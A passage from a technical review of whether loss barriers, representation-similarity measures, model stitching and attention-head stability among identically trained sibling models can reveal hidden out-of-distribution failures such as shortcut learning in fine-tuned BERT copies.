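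Position predicted behaviour on HANS fairly well, even though it was computed without any HANS examples. The correlation was 0.674, so position accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance in HANS scores. Halving the sample to 256 examples lowered the correlation to 0.65 and left the clusters unchanged. Using the loss on training examples instead of validation examples gave 0.695. Juneja and colleagues also tested sharpness, because many researchers have suspected that models in flat regions generalise better. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Its correlation with HANS scores was only 0.242, so it accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance.

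The two clusters rely on different shortcuts. The 12 copies in the small cluster averaged 9.6 per cent on the lexical-overlap pairs and seem to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The large cluster averaged 30.1 per cent. Its members are sensitive to syntax but tend to treat a premise as implying any complete clause or phrase inside it. On HANS pairs where that inference is wrong, the small cluster tends to do better, probably because its members never learned enough syntax to make the mistake. Which basin is bad therefore depends on the test, and someone has to decide that using information from outside the loss surface, as premise 4 requires.

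The same method found two clusters among 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The OOD test was PAWS-QQP, in which the questions have rearranged words. A model's position correlated with its score at 0.642, but the practical difference between the clusters was small. They averaged 0.436 and 0.424, where 1 is perfect.

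In a third task, judging whether English sentences are acceptable, one of the 48 copies stood apart from the rest. It scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources (0.576, against an average of 0.537), and its in-distribution score was almost exactly average. One model is little evidence for a general rule, but a developer who discarded this outlier would have lost the copy that did best on unfamiliar sources.

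### Whether the validation score would have done as well

Juneja and colleagues concede that the clusters also differ on ID data. Position correlates more strongly with the ID score than with the OOD score on both of the larger tasks. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

| Comparison | MNLI copies | QQP copies |
|---|---|---|
| Position from convexity gaps, with OOD score | 0.674 | 0.642 |
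| Position from convexity gaps, with ID score | 0.737 | 0.859 |
| Position from distance between weights, with OOD score | 0.600 | 0.852 |

The average MNLI accuracy was 84.4 per cent in the large cluster and 83.9 in the small one, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points in each. Two copies give different labels to 6.9 per cent of the MNLI examples, so the average variance per example, V in the earlier formula, is at most 0.035. On 9,815 examples, independent errors would then produce a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. Chance could therefore explain nearly all the spread within each cluster, but not the half-point gap between their averages.

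The small cluster's MNLI scores weaken the case for calling it a hidden failure. All 12 of its members scored about 84.2 per cent or lower, at least one standard deviation below the large cluster's average. A developer who kept only the copies above that level would have excluded the whole small cluster without measuring any barriers. The separation was clearer on QQP, where every member of the weaker cluster scored at least five standard deviations below the stronger cluster's average.

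In reply, Juneja and colleagues point out that the small cluster stands out slightly more on HANS, where all its members are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the large cluster's average, but that margin is thin. Their better argument is that the copies that do well on the clause-and-phrase pairs tend to have lower MNLI accuracy, which is hard to explain if the clusters differ only in general quality. They also warn that taking the ID scores and the convexity gaps from the same validation set may exaggerate the link between them. On balance, the experiments support premise 2 for BERT but give little support to premise 5, that a comparison catches failures other tests would miss.

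The compute required is another problem for premise 5. Interpolating between all pairs of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning the 100 QQP models took about 500. Testing each model directly on HANS requires only 100 evaluations. Measuring the loss between models may also be unnecessary, since the plain distance between their weights predicted the PAWS scores better than the convexity gap did. Juneja and colleagues suggest that basins may force models apart, and that the resulting distance matters most for how they generalise.

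### How early a run is trapped

A barrier would be more useful if it could predict a run's outcome before training ends. Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP copies after 15,000 steps, 25,000 steps and the full 34,110. Some copies in the weaker cluster that lay near the boundary moved towards the stronger one. Copies near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so further training would probably not have moved the weak ones into the stronger cluster.

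The first of these checks came 44 per cent of the way through training, so the experiment shows that a run's cluster is often predictable before the halfway point. It does not show that the cluster is predictable from the start.

The starting point of fine-tuning does seem to matter. When Juneja and colleagues trained only the small classifier on top of BERT before fine-tuning the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Training that classifier alone is a convex problem, meaning its loss has a single valley, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from about the same place. Data order can still separate runs. In the sentence-acceptability task, one of the 48 copies ended up apart from the rest, though only data order varied among them.

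Clusters do not always form. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer and with slightly different settings. Its fine-tuned copies did much better on HANS and had barriers of similar size between them, but they formed no clear clusters. A developer would therefore have learned little from the barriers about which copy to avoid.

### What a barrier implies about mechanisms

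In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) try to connect barriers to mechanisms more directly. They assume that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each input. To test a model, they change one factor at random while keeping the other factors and the correct answer fixed. If the loss does not rise, the model is invariant to that factor. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same factors.

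This definition covers which cues a model uses but not how it computes its answer from them. Two networks with quite different circuits would count as similar if they ignored the same cues. The result also depends on which factors the experimenters think to change.

Lubana and colleagues added cues to pictures to produce models with known differences. In one dataset, they put a small box in CIFAR-10 pictures, and its position indicated the class. In another, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing, with one kind of clothing for each class. They could then remove the cue, randomise it, or keep it while replacing the original picture with one from another class.

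One set of networks was trained with a box as a cue, and another without it. The networks trained with the box lost much of their accuracy when its position was randomized, while those trained without it were unaffected. Simple curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but loss rose along the straight paths between them, even after the networks' neurons were permuted to align them.

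Lubana and colleagues also took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on pictures without it. With a high learning rate (large training steps), a barrier appeared between the original network and the fine-tuned one, and the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box. With a low or medium rate, there was usually no barrier, and the network kept relying on the box. The exception was a network for which the box had predicted the class perfectly in training. It had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to change its mechanism even at these lower rates, and a barrier appeared.

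Reliance on the box can be hard to see from ordinary accuracy. After training on pictures of which 60 per cent contained the box, then gentle fine-tuning on 2,500 clean pictures, a network was 75.8 per cent accurate on clean pictures but 17.5 per cent accurate when the box was in a random position. When the box matched one class and the picture came from another, the network gave the class that matched the box 90.1 per cent of the time.

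Lubana and colleagues then deliberately created a barrier. Their fine-tuning method raises the loss on the line back to the original network and trains the new one to represent pictures the same way with or without the cue. In the same setting, accuracy with randomly placed boxes rose to 73.4 per cent, and the network followed the box on only 8.75 per cent of the replaced pictures, about the rate expected from guessing. Creating the barrier alone was less reliable, and could replace one wrong mechanism with another. On the clothing dataset, it produced a network that was 74.2 per cent accurate without the cue and 40.4 per cent accurate with it, because the network had learned to answer against the cue.

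From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two models, even after allowing for symmetries such as permutation, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar. They argue that this holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer, but the theorem they state for that network runs in the other direction: models that rely on cues of different complexity can't be linearly connected. Most of the support for the conjecture therefore comes from the experiments, whose models differ in training data or fine-tuning, not just in seed. The RoBERTa copies would be a good test among siblings, because the conjecture implies that the barriers between them reflect different invariances. However, the barriers alone wouldn't reveal what those invariances are.

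### Why the absence of a barrier proves little

Models can have no barrier between them and still use different mechanisms, so the converse of the conjecture is false. In the two-cue model, siblings A and B ended with colour and shape weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The weights add up to 1 at every point on the line between the siblings, so the training loss is zero throughout. The barrier height and the convexity gap are therefore both zero, even though A follows colour and B follows shape.

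Strictly speaking, Lubana and colleagues' definition does not separate A from B, because each is at least slightly sensitive to both cues and so is invariant to neither. It does separate (1, 0), which ignores shape, from (0, 1), which ignores colour. These two models lie on the same line, so there is no barrier between them either.

Measuring the loss on conflicting inputs would not produce a barrier either. If colour is the right cue, the loss on those inputs is 0.04 for A, 3.24 for B and 1 at the midpoint, which is well below the average of A's and B's losses, 1.64. The squared loss of a linear model is convex in its weights, so no choice of data can put a barrier between two such models. A's and B's losses on the conflicting inputs do show the difference between them, but measuring those losses is just direct testing.

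Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models. They expect that, in general, a straight line can connect two mechanisms only if they are about equally complex. Barriers should therefore work best for telling apart a sibling that learned a simple shortcut from one that learned something harder, and worst for telling apart two siblings that rely on equally simple cues.

Two very wide siblings may also have no loss barrier between them even though their mechanisms are quite different. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* finds that widening a network makes linear connections more likely, even without reordering the neurons, because the mixed network begins to behave like an ensemble, which combines the two models' outputs. An ensemble of two different mechanisms can have a low loss on ID data because both give the right answers there.

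### Transformers and larger language models

Permuting (reordering) neurons is not enough to align transformers that were trained from scratch. Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to a shared vector, called the residual stream. Rotating this vector, and adjusting all the weights that read or write it to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Two siblings can therefore differ by a rotation that no permutation would undo. This symmetry requires a particular form of normalisation (the step that rescales the vector), but Theus and colleagues show how to rewrite the other common form to fit.

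The experiments used small vision transformers trained with four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two six-layer GPT-2-style language models trained on books. The table gives the loss barrier that remained after each alignment method.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Match activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Match weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
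| Learn the alignment, with only permutations in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learn the alignment, with rotations in the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token (a word or part of one). An extra loss of 4.35 typically cuts this probability to about 1/77 of its previous value, which ruins the model. An extra 0.41 cuts it by about a third.

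These results show that a barrier between siblings trained from scratch doesn't by itself mean they learned different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues thought symmetries other than permutation were unlikely to matter much, but the vision transformers had a barrier of about 0.5 when aligned with permutations alone and none when rotations were also allowed. The remaining barrier of 0.41 between the language models could reflect a real difference or a failure to find the best alignment, because every alignment method gives only an upper limit on the smallest possible barrier.

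Tests on language models have since grown somewhat larger. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) includes 12-layer GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia text, which are still small by current standards. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* observes that vision transformers seem easier to align than language models, as the results of Theus and colleagues suggest. The general pattern has not changed. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes linear connections as typically absent between raw weights but often present after accounting for the symmetries.

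The trend with size is less encouraging for fine-tuned siblings, which need no alignment, because the barriers between them can disappear as models grow. Juneja and colleagues repeated their interpolations on four sizes of BERT, again choosing the copies that did best, worst and about average on HANS. Barriers separated all the copies of the smallest model, including those that behaved alike. There were no barriers between copies of the largest model, even between the best and worst. If larger language models follow the same trend, their fine-tuned siblings will all share one basin, and barriers will not distinguish the good ones from the bad.

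## Similarity of internal representations

Loss barriers compare siblings through their weights. Researchers can also compare their activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce while processing an input. They run two siblings on the same ID examples and calculate how similar the activations are in each layer. If siblings that behave differently on OOD data already have different activations on ID examples, premise 2 holds, and the comparison shows which layers differ.

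### Three measures and what they ignore

A layer's representation of n examples is a table of activations, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron. Let X and Y be two siblings' tables for the same examples, after subtracting each column's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing them by linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

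CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each pair of examples has a dot product between its two rows in X, which is large when the first sibling represents the two examples alike, and a corresponding dot product in Y for the second sibling. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the list of dot products from X and the list from Y. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

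Rotating all of a sibling's activations or multiplying them all by the same constant does not change CKA. Reordering neurons counts as a rotation, so CKA, unlike loss barriers, does not require first aligning the neurons of siblings trained from scratch. CKA does not measure whether later layers use the activations being compared.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which the activations vary least, typically keeping enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the variance. It then pairs directions in the two siblings so that their activations correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. This average also doesn't depend on rotation or scale, or on how much the activations vary along each remaining direction. A variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to the directions that contribute most to the activations.

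CKA and SVCCA can give very different results because they treat variance differently. Suppose two siblings share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has a private direction with a variance of 10, uncorrelated with the other's. CKA is 100² / (100² + 10²) = 0.99, so the siblings look almost identical. SVCCA averages a correlation of 1 and a correlation of 0, giving 0.5. If the private directions determine how the siblings behave on OOD data, the CKA score is badly misleading.

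Kornblith and colleagues preferred CKA because it was better at matching layers. They trained ten small image classifiers from different starting weights and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another network. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with at most 15.1 per cent for SVCCA, although all the measures passed this test on transformers. A measure does well on the test by treating siblings as alike, but finding hidden failures requires a measure that also detects their differences.

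Model stitching takes the later layers into account. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a simple trainable layer, usually a linear one, and kept everything else fixed. The stitching penalty is the loss of the best hybrid minus the loss of the network that supplied the later layers. The penalty isn't affected by differences a linear layer can undo, including rotation and scale, or by anything unnecessary for the later layers to perform the task. For example, adding a thousand random neurons to a layer would lower CKA, but the stitching layer could drop them.

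Stitching together image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. CKA between such networks varied with the architecture and task, and could be as low as 0. Stitching therefore gives a smaller baseline difference between siblings, which helps only if failing siblings still differ by noticeably more.

### Why the two-cue siblings look identical

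In the two-cue model, sibling A has colour and shape weights of (0.9, 0.1) and sibling B has (0.1, 0.9). Each weighted cue can be treated as a neuron, with the model's output being the sum of the two activations. On training data both cues equal the right answer, y, so the activations are (0.9y, 0.1y) in A and (0.1y, 0.9y) in B. For two examples with answers y and y′, the dot product is 0.81yy′ + 0.01yy′ = 0.82yy′ in both siblings. Because the dot products match for every pair of examples, CKA is exactly 1, even though A relies mostly on colour and B mostly on shape.

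The other measures do no better. SVCCA is also 1, because each sibling's activations vary along a single direction and are perfectly correlated. The stitching penalty is 0 even without a trainable layer, because adding A's two activations gives the right answer on every training example.

If all four combinations of cues are equally common, CKA falls to 2 × 0.81 × 0.01 / (0.81² + 0.01²), or about 0.025. The difference is then obvious, but anyone who has these inputs can test the models directly.

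This example is extreme because its cues never disagree in training. If real cues disagree on even a few in-distribution examples, siblings that weight them differently may represent those examples differently. Experiments are needed to determine whether the difference is large enough to detect.

### The ten best and ten worst BERTs

The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI are again the main test case. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) uses the ten that did best on the lexical-overlap part of HANS and the ten that did worst. These form 190 pairs, of which 45 contain two good copies, 45 contain two bad ones and 100 contain one of each. The paper compares each pair on MNLI data alone, using CKA and identity stitching, which joins two networks without a trainable layer.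 Identity stitching suits these models because fine-tuned copies of one parent seem to keep their neurons in the same order.

Joining the early layers of one copy to the rest of another barely reduced accuracy when the first copy supplied up to three-quarters of the layers, whichever groups the copies came from. Beyond that point, joining a good copy to a bad one significantly reduced MNLI accuracy, while joining two copies from the same group still had almost no effect.

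CKA separated the groups in the same layers, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One sentence reports that the CKA measure is higher between groups than within them, which would mean that a good copy resembles a bad one more than it resembles another good one. But the appendix converts CKA into a distance, by taking its arccosine at each layer and combining the layers, and reports that the groups form two distinct clusters under that distance. A good copy and a bad one must therefore be further apart and have lower CKA than two copies from the same group, so the sentence reporting higher CKA probably refers to dissimilarity.

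Brown and colleagues conclude that all the copies build generally useful features in their early layers and settle on a shortcut or a better rule only in the last ones. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have left every copy's early layers close to those of their common parent. Either way, someone looking for the cause of the bad behaviour can start with the last three of BERT's twelve layers.

The result is weaker as a diagnosis. Brown and colleagues used HANS scores to form the groups, then showed that the groups differ. They did not try to recover the groups without those scores by clustering the copies on similarity, and they left out the 80 copies in the middle, which would be the hardest to classify. The 190 pairs also come from only 20 models, so they provide much less evidence than 190 independent observations would.

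The study also does not independently confirm the loss-barrier result, because Juneja and colleagues used the same 100 models and a related method. Both studies combine the weights of two siblings and measure how well the hybrid does on MNLI. If the link between internal differences and HANS scores exists only in these models, both studies would have the same error.

### An odd member of the Pythia family

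In the same paper, CKA identified an unusual model without using any labels. Brown and colleagues compared the versions of the Pythia language model with 1, 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The middle layers of the 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion versions were highly similar, but those of Pythia-2.8b had low similarity to all three. The difference began in the early layers, where the first three layers of the other models formed a block with similar activations, while the block in Pythia-2.8b contained only two.

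Pythia-2.8b has an irregular architecture. Its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, use vectors of length 80, compared with 256, 128 and 128 in the 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameter versions. The part of each vector that encodes word order is also shorter, at 20 numbers instead of 64, 32 and 32. Brown and colleagues offer the small heads as a possible explanation. Testing it would require retraining the model with larger heads.

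These models differ in size as well as in this setting, so they are not siblings. Pythia-2.8b was also not a known failure, since performance across the family improved steadily with size. The case shows that CKA can flag an outlier that benchmark scores don't reveal. But the irregularity could also have been found by reading the model's configuration file, and nothing suggests that it made the model behave badly.

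### Similarity and behaviour across whole groups of siblings

A better test is to include every sibling and check whether the distance between their representations predicts differences in their behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the sibling with the best out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy as a reference, measured how far the others' representations were from it on in-distribution data, and compared those distances with the gaps in OOD accuracy. They also tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

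The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over layers. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the other siblings by their distance from the best one puts them in exactly the right order.

| Siblings | OOD test | PWCCA | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERTs fine-tuned from one parent | HANS, lexical overlap | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| 100 smaller BERTs, from ten pre-training runs | Antonyms | 0.204 | 0.243 | 0.227 |
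| The same 100 smaller BERTs | Numbers | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| 100 image classifiers trained from scratch | Damaged CIFAR-10 pictures | – | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The first row is the best evidence that these measures respond to differences that matter, because it covers all 100 copies of McCoy and colleagues' BERT instead of only the extremes. But it still uses the same set of models, and the procedure needs HANS scores to choose the reference copy. Without a copy already known to be good, the distances would not show which copies to avoid, so premise 4 remains unmet.

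The results in the other rows are discouraging. Correlations were weak on the antonym test, and most layers showed no significant relationship on the number test. For image classifiers trained from scratch, similarity on ID data barely predicted accuracy on corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest that OOD accuracy varied less in these groups than on HANS, so there was less variation to detect, and that differences between pre-training runs may obscure the relevant differences. If the second explanation is right, the measures work best on models fine-tuned from the same parent, because these have the smallest baseline differences.

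Ding and colleagues also tested how much a representation could be damaged before each similarity measure detected the change. They deleted directions of variation from the last layer of a pre-trained BERT, starting with the smallest. At each step they trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two models pre-trained from different seeds, which is the baseline difference in premise 3.

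CKA did not reach that level until 97 per cent of the directions had been removed, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing would give 50). The Procrustes distance reached it with about 85 per cent removed and accuracy at 70 per cent, and PWCCA with about 55 per cent removed and accuracy at 75 per cent. CKA responds so late because the directions with the most variance dominate it, as in the numerical example above.

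PWCCA has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to the seed. By this measure, the seventh layer of one BERT was further from the seventh layer of a sibling than from any other layer of its own network. Yet PWCCA also had the highest correlation with HANS scores, so some of that sensitivity reflects real differences in behaviour. A measure designed to ignore all variation between siblings would miss those differences.

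### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

CKA can also be low when two representations differ only in ways that don't affect the output. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving some examples' activations far enough in one direction can bring the CKA between the original and moved activations close to zero, even when a layer that ignores that direction would produce the same output. Moving a single example is enough. If that example is typical, CKA falls towards roughly √D/n, where n is the number of examples and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 10,000 examples and a D of 100, the limit is about 0.001.

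Davari and colleagues took the activations from an image classifier's last hidden layer and moved all those for one class of pictures, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped towards zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving the activations for a single picture had the same effect, but only over a much larger distance.

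They then retrained a classifier to produce chosen CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the originals. Its accuracy was 85.9 per cent before retraining, 85.5 per cent after they maximised the scores between all layers and 85.4 per cent after they minimised them. They could also make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of accuracy.

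High scores can be just as misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with one trained to memorise random labels and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters in those layers looked completely different and were not equally useful.

Nobody deliberately manipulates CKA when training ordinary siblings, and Davari and colleagues accept that many applications may never encounter these problems. But a few extreme examples can occur naturally, and the paper cites earlier work in which a handful of dominant data points caused a striking pattern of high CKA in large networks. It is therefore worth checking whether an unusual CKA score persists after a few examples are removed before treating the sibling as suspect.

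Redundant neurons can have a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory*, a 2026 theoretical paper, proves that duplicating features can by itself push linear CKA to zero. Suppose two siblings have the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance, but one has ten copies of the first feature and one of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and ten of the second. CKA is then 2 × 10 / (10² + 1), or about 0.20, although both siblings contain the same information.

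### Stitching models that rely on different cues

Stitching avoids the problem of duplicated features, but it can make quite different models look alike. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together models with very different biases. They could even stitch clustered random noise into networks trained on handwritten digits or photographs. Bansal and colleagues had found a high penalty when they stitched in an untrained network, and took this as evidence that the stitching layer doesn't simply learn the task. The noise result shows that this check is not sufficient, because if the noise falls into one cluster per class, a linear layer only has to map each cluster to where the receiving network represents that class.

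The training objective of the stitching layer may be part of the problem. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) finds that training the stitching layer for task accuracy can make a network layer appear more similar to a different layer than to itself. Training the stitching layer to match activations directly was more reliable.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that changing the objective was not enough, so they changed the inputs. For each training picture, they start with random noise and adjust it until the first model's activations at the join almost match those for the picture. They train the stitching layer on these artificial inputs to reproduce the second model's responses, then test the hybrid on ordinary pictures. If the second model depends on something that the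 first ignores, it will respond differently to the artificial inputs than to the originals, and the stitching layer will learn the wrong mapping.

The two-cue model shows why this can work. One model uses only colour, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only shape, with weights (0, 1). The first model produces identical activations for an input with both cues at +1 and an input with colour +1 and shape −1, but the second model gives these inputs opposite answers. No stitching layer placed after the first model can therefore reproduce both of the second model's answers.

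In the main experiment, the second model was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. One of the models compared with it was trained on pictures in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class, and it did barely better than chance on pictures without the pixel. Standard stitching still gave its deep layers a high similarity to those of the ordinary classifier. With the artificial inputs, the hybrid's agreement with the ordinary classifier quickly fell to chance. A sibling of the ordinary classifier with a different seed scored much closer to the classifier itself but did not match it.

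This method is attractive for premise 5 because it builds its artificial inputs from the model and the ID data, so nobody has to name the cue in advance. So far it has been tested only on image classifiers, and the models that relied on different cues had different training data. It still needs to be tested on siblings with equal validation scores but different OOD behaviour.

### Which measures respond to the differences that matter

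The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, applying six tests to 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph models. No measure was consistently best. CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

Two of the tests apply directly to sibling models. The first checks whether, among ten models that differ only in seed, those with similar representations also make similar predictions on ID data. The second uses groups of five models, each group trained on data in which an artificial cue reveals the label to a different degree, and checks whether models from the same group are more alike than models from different groups. The table gives results for a BERT that classifies film reviews and a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs. Jaccard similarity measures how much an example's nearest neighbours overlap between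 two models.

| Measure | Correlation with similar predictions: BERT | ResNet-18 | Separating models by cue (1 is perfect): BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for ResNet-18 are less useful than they look, because Klabunde and colleagues randomised the cue in the test pictures. Doing so requires knowing the cue, and anyone who knows it could directly measure how much each model relies on it. Even with the cue randomised, no similarity measure scored above 0.64 on BERT.

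PWCCA did best on the 100 BERTs that share a parent, but its correlation is negative on Klabunde and colleagues' BERTs. A likely reason is that these came from different pre-training runs, and harmless differences between those runs have a large effect on PWCCA. A measure that works on one kind of sibling may therefore fail on another.

For fine-tuned copies of one parent, the Procrustes distance is the most dependable measure. It nearly matched PWCCA on HANS, detected damage earlier than CKA and was less affected by the pre-training seed than PWCCA. CKA is better for matching layers and for locating a known difference. For siblings trained from scratch, none of these measures has reliably predicted OOD accuracy from ID data. A later section discusses the claim that activation measures cannot detect rerouted circuits.

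None of these methods identifies the bad sibling, either. CKA and the Procrustes distance are symmetric, so they give the same value whichever model comes first. Stitching does depend on the order, and Bansal and colleagues found that early layers trained on more data could improve a weaker network. But they measured in-distribution performance, and a hidden failure by definition matches its siblings on that.

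## How much siblings' mechanisms and explanations differ anyway

Premise 3 is that a hidden failure leaves a trace larger than the baseline difference. There was already some reason to doubt this, because some similarity scores are very sensitive to the seed. Attention heads, features and circuits describe a model in more detail than a single score, but healthy siblings can also look different in more ways when compared in that detail.

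Explanations of two siblings can differ for three reasons, all of which can arise in the two-cue model. The first is that the siblings compute differently, as when A relies mostly on colour and B mostly on shape. The second is that they compute the same thing in different places. A sibling with A's weights but its two neurons swapped behaves exactly like A, yet a neuron-by-neuron comparison would pair the colour neuron of one with the shape neuron of the other.

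The remaining possibility is that the explanation method is unstable. Suppose a method explains A by fitting the formula a × colour + b × shape to A's outputs on training examples. The cues always agree on those examples, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The method might return (0.9, 0.1) on one run and (0.2, 0.8) on the next, even though A hasn't changed.

Each cause has its own control.

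| Cause of the difference | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The method is unstable | Rerun it on one sibling | Reruns differ as much as siblings do |
| The same computation is in different places | Match or align the components first | The difference disappears |
| The siblings compute differently | Make the same change to both and compare the effects | The effects differ |

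Early work shows how hard it is to interpret a difference without these controls. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers with ten seeds each and identified the words that mattered most to each sibling's decisions. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed between siblings. In one example, two siblings classified the same text correctly and confidently while attending to completely different words.

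A fixed model produces the same attention weights every time for the same input, so that difference must come from the siblings. But it doesn't prove that they used different evidence. In some of these networks, the internal state at each word also carries information about the words around it, so two siblings could get the same information by attending to different words.

### How well attention heads match

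An attention head in a language model gives each token weights over itself and the tokens before it. Each token's weights add up to 1, and the weights for all the tokens form the head's attention pattern. The rows and columns of a pattern stand for tokens rather than neurons, so patterns from two siblings can be compared directly, whether or not they can predict out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour.

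Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used this to measure how reliably a head reappears when someone retrains the model. They calculate a head's stability in four steps:

1. Run two siblings on the same prompt and take the cosine similarity between the head's attention pattern and that of each head in the same layer of the other sibling.
2. Average each of these similarities over the prompts (100 in the main analysis).
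3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
4. Repeat with every other sibling and average the best matches.

Suppose a head has average similarities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 with the three heads in the same layer of one sibling, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 with those of another. Its best matches are 0.9 and 0.7, so its stability is their average, 0.8. Using the best match makes the order of the heads irrelevant, but two heads can match the same head in a sibling.

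Bali and colleagues trained 26 configurations of small language models. They trained 50 siblings of each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five of each version of GPT-2-small (12 layers, 124 million parameters). In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep configurations.

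Heads moving to another layer don't explain the dip. When Bali and colleagues let each head match any head in any layer, the scores rose slightly but the pattern stayed the same. Most of the best matches were still in the same layer, though in the middle of the network more of them came from neighbouring layers.

Attention weights are never negative, so even very different heads can have patterns with a high cosine similarity. A stability of 0.70 therefore does not mean that siblings agree on 70 per cent of what a head does. For example, if one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another attends only to the previous token, the cosine between their patterns on a prompt of n tokens is √(H/n), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.54 for 10 and 0.30 for 50.

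The calculation could also partly explain why stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute the drop to more variable interactions between tokens, but the score would also fall with prompt length for two heads with fixed, different behaviors. Scores from prompts of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

The perfect score in the first layer is also less impressive than it looks. Heads in early and late layers tend to resemble the others in their layer, so a good match is easy to find. Middle-layer heads are the most distinctive and have the largest baseline difference between siblings. Unfortunately, distinctive heads are also the most likely to interest someone looking for the cause of a failure.

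A diagnosis also cannot ignore unstable heads. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and recorded the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Unstable heads became relatively more important in deeper layers, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Weight decay made heads more stable. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues retrained every configuration with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay differently. Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but little in the ordinary 2- and 4-layer models. Validation perplexity hardly changed.

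A training setting that barely affects the validation score can therefore change the baseline considerably, so the baseline has to come from siblings with exactly the same settings. A lower baseline should make an unusual sibling easier to spot. But weight decay may also remove some of the differences that cause hidden failures, as it would in the two-cue model, and Bali and colleagues did not measure OOD behaviour.

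### When a circuit counts as the same

If a head performs the same job in layer 3 of one sibling and layer 4 of another, whether the two have the same circuit depends on the definition. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same thing.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
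- **Development:** they form at the same stage of training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
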